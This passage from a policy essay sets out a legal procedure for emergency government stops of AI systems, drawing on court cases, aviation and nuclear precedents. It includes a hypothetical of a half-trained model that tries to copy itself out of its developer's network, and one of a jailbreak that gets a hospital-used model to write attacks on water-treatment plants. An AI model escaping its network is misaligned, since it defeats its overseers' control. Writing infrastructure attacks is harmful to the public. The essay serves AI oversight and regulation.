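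American judges can act faster on a narrower request. Renaming a feature, for example, is much easier to order and to obey than making a model safe. In November 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily restrained OpenAI at the request of Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, 2025). A longer injunction followed in February 2026. It only required OpenAI to stop using the name "cameo" in its video generator (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026).

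### Ireland's case against X

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and got a result in a day. Consumer groups had already complained about the practice, according to Pinsent Masons (2024). It was the first time the regulator had used its power to seek a court order when it sees an urgent need to protect people's data rights.

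X agreed in court on 8 August to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator had already dealt with the company at length, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), so X knew what the complaint was. The judge thought the matter was urgent because X had used the data for months before adding protections that it seemed to accept were necessary. She relied on a letter for the fact that X was training Grok on the posts, but sounded unsure which version, calling it "the Grok 1 I think it is" (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

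X made the promise permanent on 4 September, and the court closed the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024) adds that X committed to delete the posts.

The agreement stopped X from using certain data but let it carry on developing Grok, so X could accept it without giving up much. The regulator's announcement doesn't mention removing what Grok had already learned from the posts. X held the important facts in this case, as OpenAI does in Florida's, so neither case shows how a court would handle a stop based on a government's secrets, which might need a closed proceeding.

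### A sequence for AI

None of these cases offers a complete procedure, but their best features fit together. The time limits below are only suggestions.

Officials should give the operator notice first, unless a warning would defeat the purpose of the stop. Even an hour's notice might have saved No-IP's customers. But officials can't always tell which operators would use the hour to delete logs or publish the model's weights. They can reduce that risk by first ordering the cloud supplier to preserve records and block large outgoing transfers. If they have specific evidence that the operator would publish the weights, they should skip the notice.

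Officials should also use the *narrowest effective measure*. They should specify what has to stop, let the operator choose how to stop it, and order a full shutdown only if that fails. This means trusting the engineers whose safeguards have just failed, and a filter that looks adequate may leave the danger in place. Someone independent should therefore test the operator's fix, and the operator should have a short deadline when lives are at risk.

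A *named decision-maker* should sign the order and give reasons, as Elwell did. A signature doesn't guarantee an independent decision. President Trump announced the MAX grounding himself, before the FAA published its order. An official who knows they will be named in the newspapers after an attack may also stop too many models. But when nobody signs, judges and legislators have nobody to question, and pressure from superiors is harder to see.

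A *second confirmation* should come from people who did not produce the original evidence, because two independent warnings are much more convincing than one. Peach Bottom's inspectors had a week to get one, but officials facing an attack that is already under way may have no time. They could act on one source and seek confirmation within 24 hours. The order would lapse if confirmation didn't arrive, so a mistaken stop would last at most a day.

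A short expiry makes officials justify continuing the stop. Fourteen days, as in the botnet cases, seems reasonable for most systems. But the danger may last longer than that, and an operator might stall until the order runs out, so a judge should be able to renew it. To keep renewal from becoming routine, the judge should grant it only if officials explain what they have learned since the last order.

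The *hearing* could use the NRC's two stages. Within three days, a judge would decide whether there was enough evidence to act immediately, and the full dispute would follow before the order expired. With only three days to understand a frontier model, judges may simply defer to officials, though an independent technical adviser would help. Preparing for court would also take the operator's best engineers away from fixing the problem, but an operator that would rather spend the time on repairs can agree to postpone the hearing.

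Officials should also state a *condition for restart*. "Make the model safe" is too vague, and the reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass was probably impossible to meet. But officials may not know at first what is wrong. The FAA could not have listed the design changes the MAX needed in March 2019, and a condition written too early might let a dangerous system return. Officials could start with a question, such as whether the model can still write attacks on a certain controller, and add to it later only if they give written reasons.

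*Compensation* is the hardest item to justify politically. In March 1989 someone phoned the US embassy in Santiago and said Chilean fruit had been poisoned. American inspectors found cyanide in two grapes, and the Food and Drug Administration blocked Chilean fruit for several days. Inspectors found no more poison, but growers and importers lost a great deal of money. In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected their claims for damages because the law protects officials' policy judgements from such suits.

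This leaves a gap in the reasoning of the poultry case, where the owner's right to damages helped justify acting before a hearing. Court bonds don't fill that gap, because the federal government doesn't have to post one and a private applicant usually owes no more than the amount of its bond.

Officials who fear a huge compensation bill might delay a stop even when people could die as a result. Taxpayers would also resent paying some of the richest companies in the world. A law could limit compensation to cases where officials lacked adequate evidence when they acted, or continued a stop after the evidence had proved unsound. The government would owe nothing for an honest decision that turned out to be wrong. This is less generous to operators, but it would still penalize carelessness and would not discourage officials from acting out of caution.

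### Stopping a training run

Suppose a whistleblower reports that managers hid a test in which a half-trained model tried to copy itself out of the company's network. The training run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, so the chips cost $100,000 an hour. The developer saves a checkpoint every hour.

If officials cut the power, the developer loses up to an hour of work, worth about $100,000. If they let the run reach its next checkpoint, much as planes in the air are allowed to land, the developer loses almost nothing. The larger cost is idle machines, at $2.4 million a day, or about $34 million over 14 days. The developer can reduce this cost by using the chips for something else, unless there is evidence that the model has already spread to other machines. These figures are invented and leave out the value of two weeks' lead over competitors, which may be worth more than the computing.

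The pause also makes the evidence easier to test. An evaluator can load the latest checkpoint into an isolated system and repeat the hidden test while the developer's lawyers prepare for the hearing.

### Stopping a service that hospitals use

Suppose 400 hospitals use a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and a new jailbreak gets the same model to write working attacks on water-treatment plants. A sudden shutdown would protect the water supply, but a tired doctor might then miss a combination that the model would have caught, and the patient might die without anyone connecting the death to the shutdown.

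In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone appointments and operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Similarly, an AI model may be quick to switch back on while a hospital is still catching up on postponed work.

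Hospitals that have a paper procedure for checking prescriptions may not have practised it for years, and they may have cut pharmacy staff because the model did most of the checking. The longer they have relied on the model, the less useful it is to tell them to go back to the paper procedure.

The table applies the sequence to both cases.

| | Training run | Hospital service |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | One hour, after the supplier secures the checkpoints | Immediate for the operator; hospitals hear before any loss of access |
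| **Narrowest measure** | Pause at the next checkpoint and isolate the copies | Block the jailbreak; if that fails, restrict access to verified hospitals |
| **Decision-maker** | The named AI official | The same official, after asking health officials what would break |
| **Second confirmation** | An evaluator repeats the hidden test | An evaluator repeats the jailbreak before hospitals lose access |
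| **Expiry** | 14 days | 14 days for other users; 48 hours for hospitals |
| **First hearing** | Within three days | Within three days for other users; within 24 hours for hospitals |
| **Condition for restart** | An evaluator can explain the hidden result and the developer has fixed its cause | The jailbreak no longer produces working attacks |
| **Compensation** | Idle machines and staff | Hospitals' extra costs first, then the operator's losses |

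Keeping the hospitals connected works because the danger comes from other users. In June, officials similarly let approved organisations back onto Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. But a criminal who steals a hospital worker's password can use the jailbreak too. The operator could limit hospital accounts to prescription checks, which would leave little room for hacking.

The exemption would be terrible if the fault were in the prescription checks, for example if the model had started approving fatal doses of a common blood thinner. Hospitals should then be the first to stop using it. Officials should tell them exactly which advice to distrust without waiting for the second confirmation, because checking blood-thinner doses by hand for a day is much less disruptive than shutting down the whole service.

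The operator could switch hospitals to an older model, provided they had tested it beforehand. An older model that misreads a hospital's records could be more dangerous than having no model. Hospitals and operators should therefore rehearse the switch, ideally on a quiet afternoon with extra pharmacists on duty.
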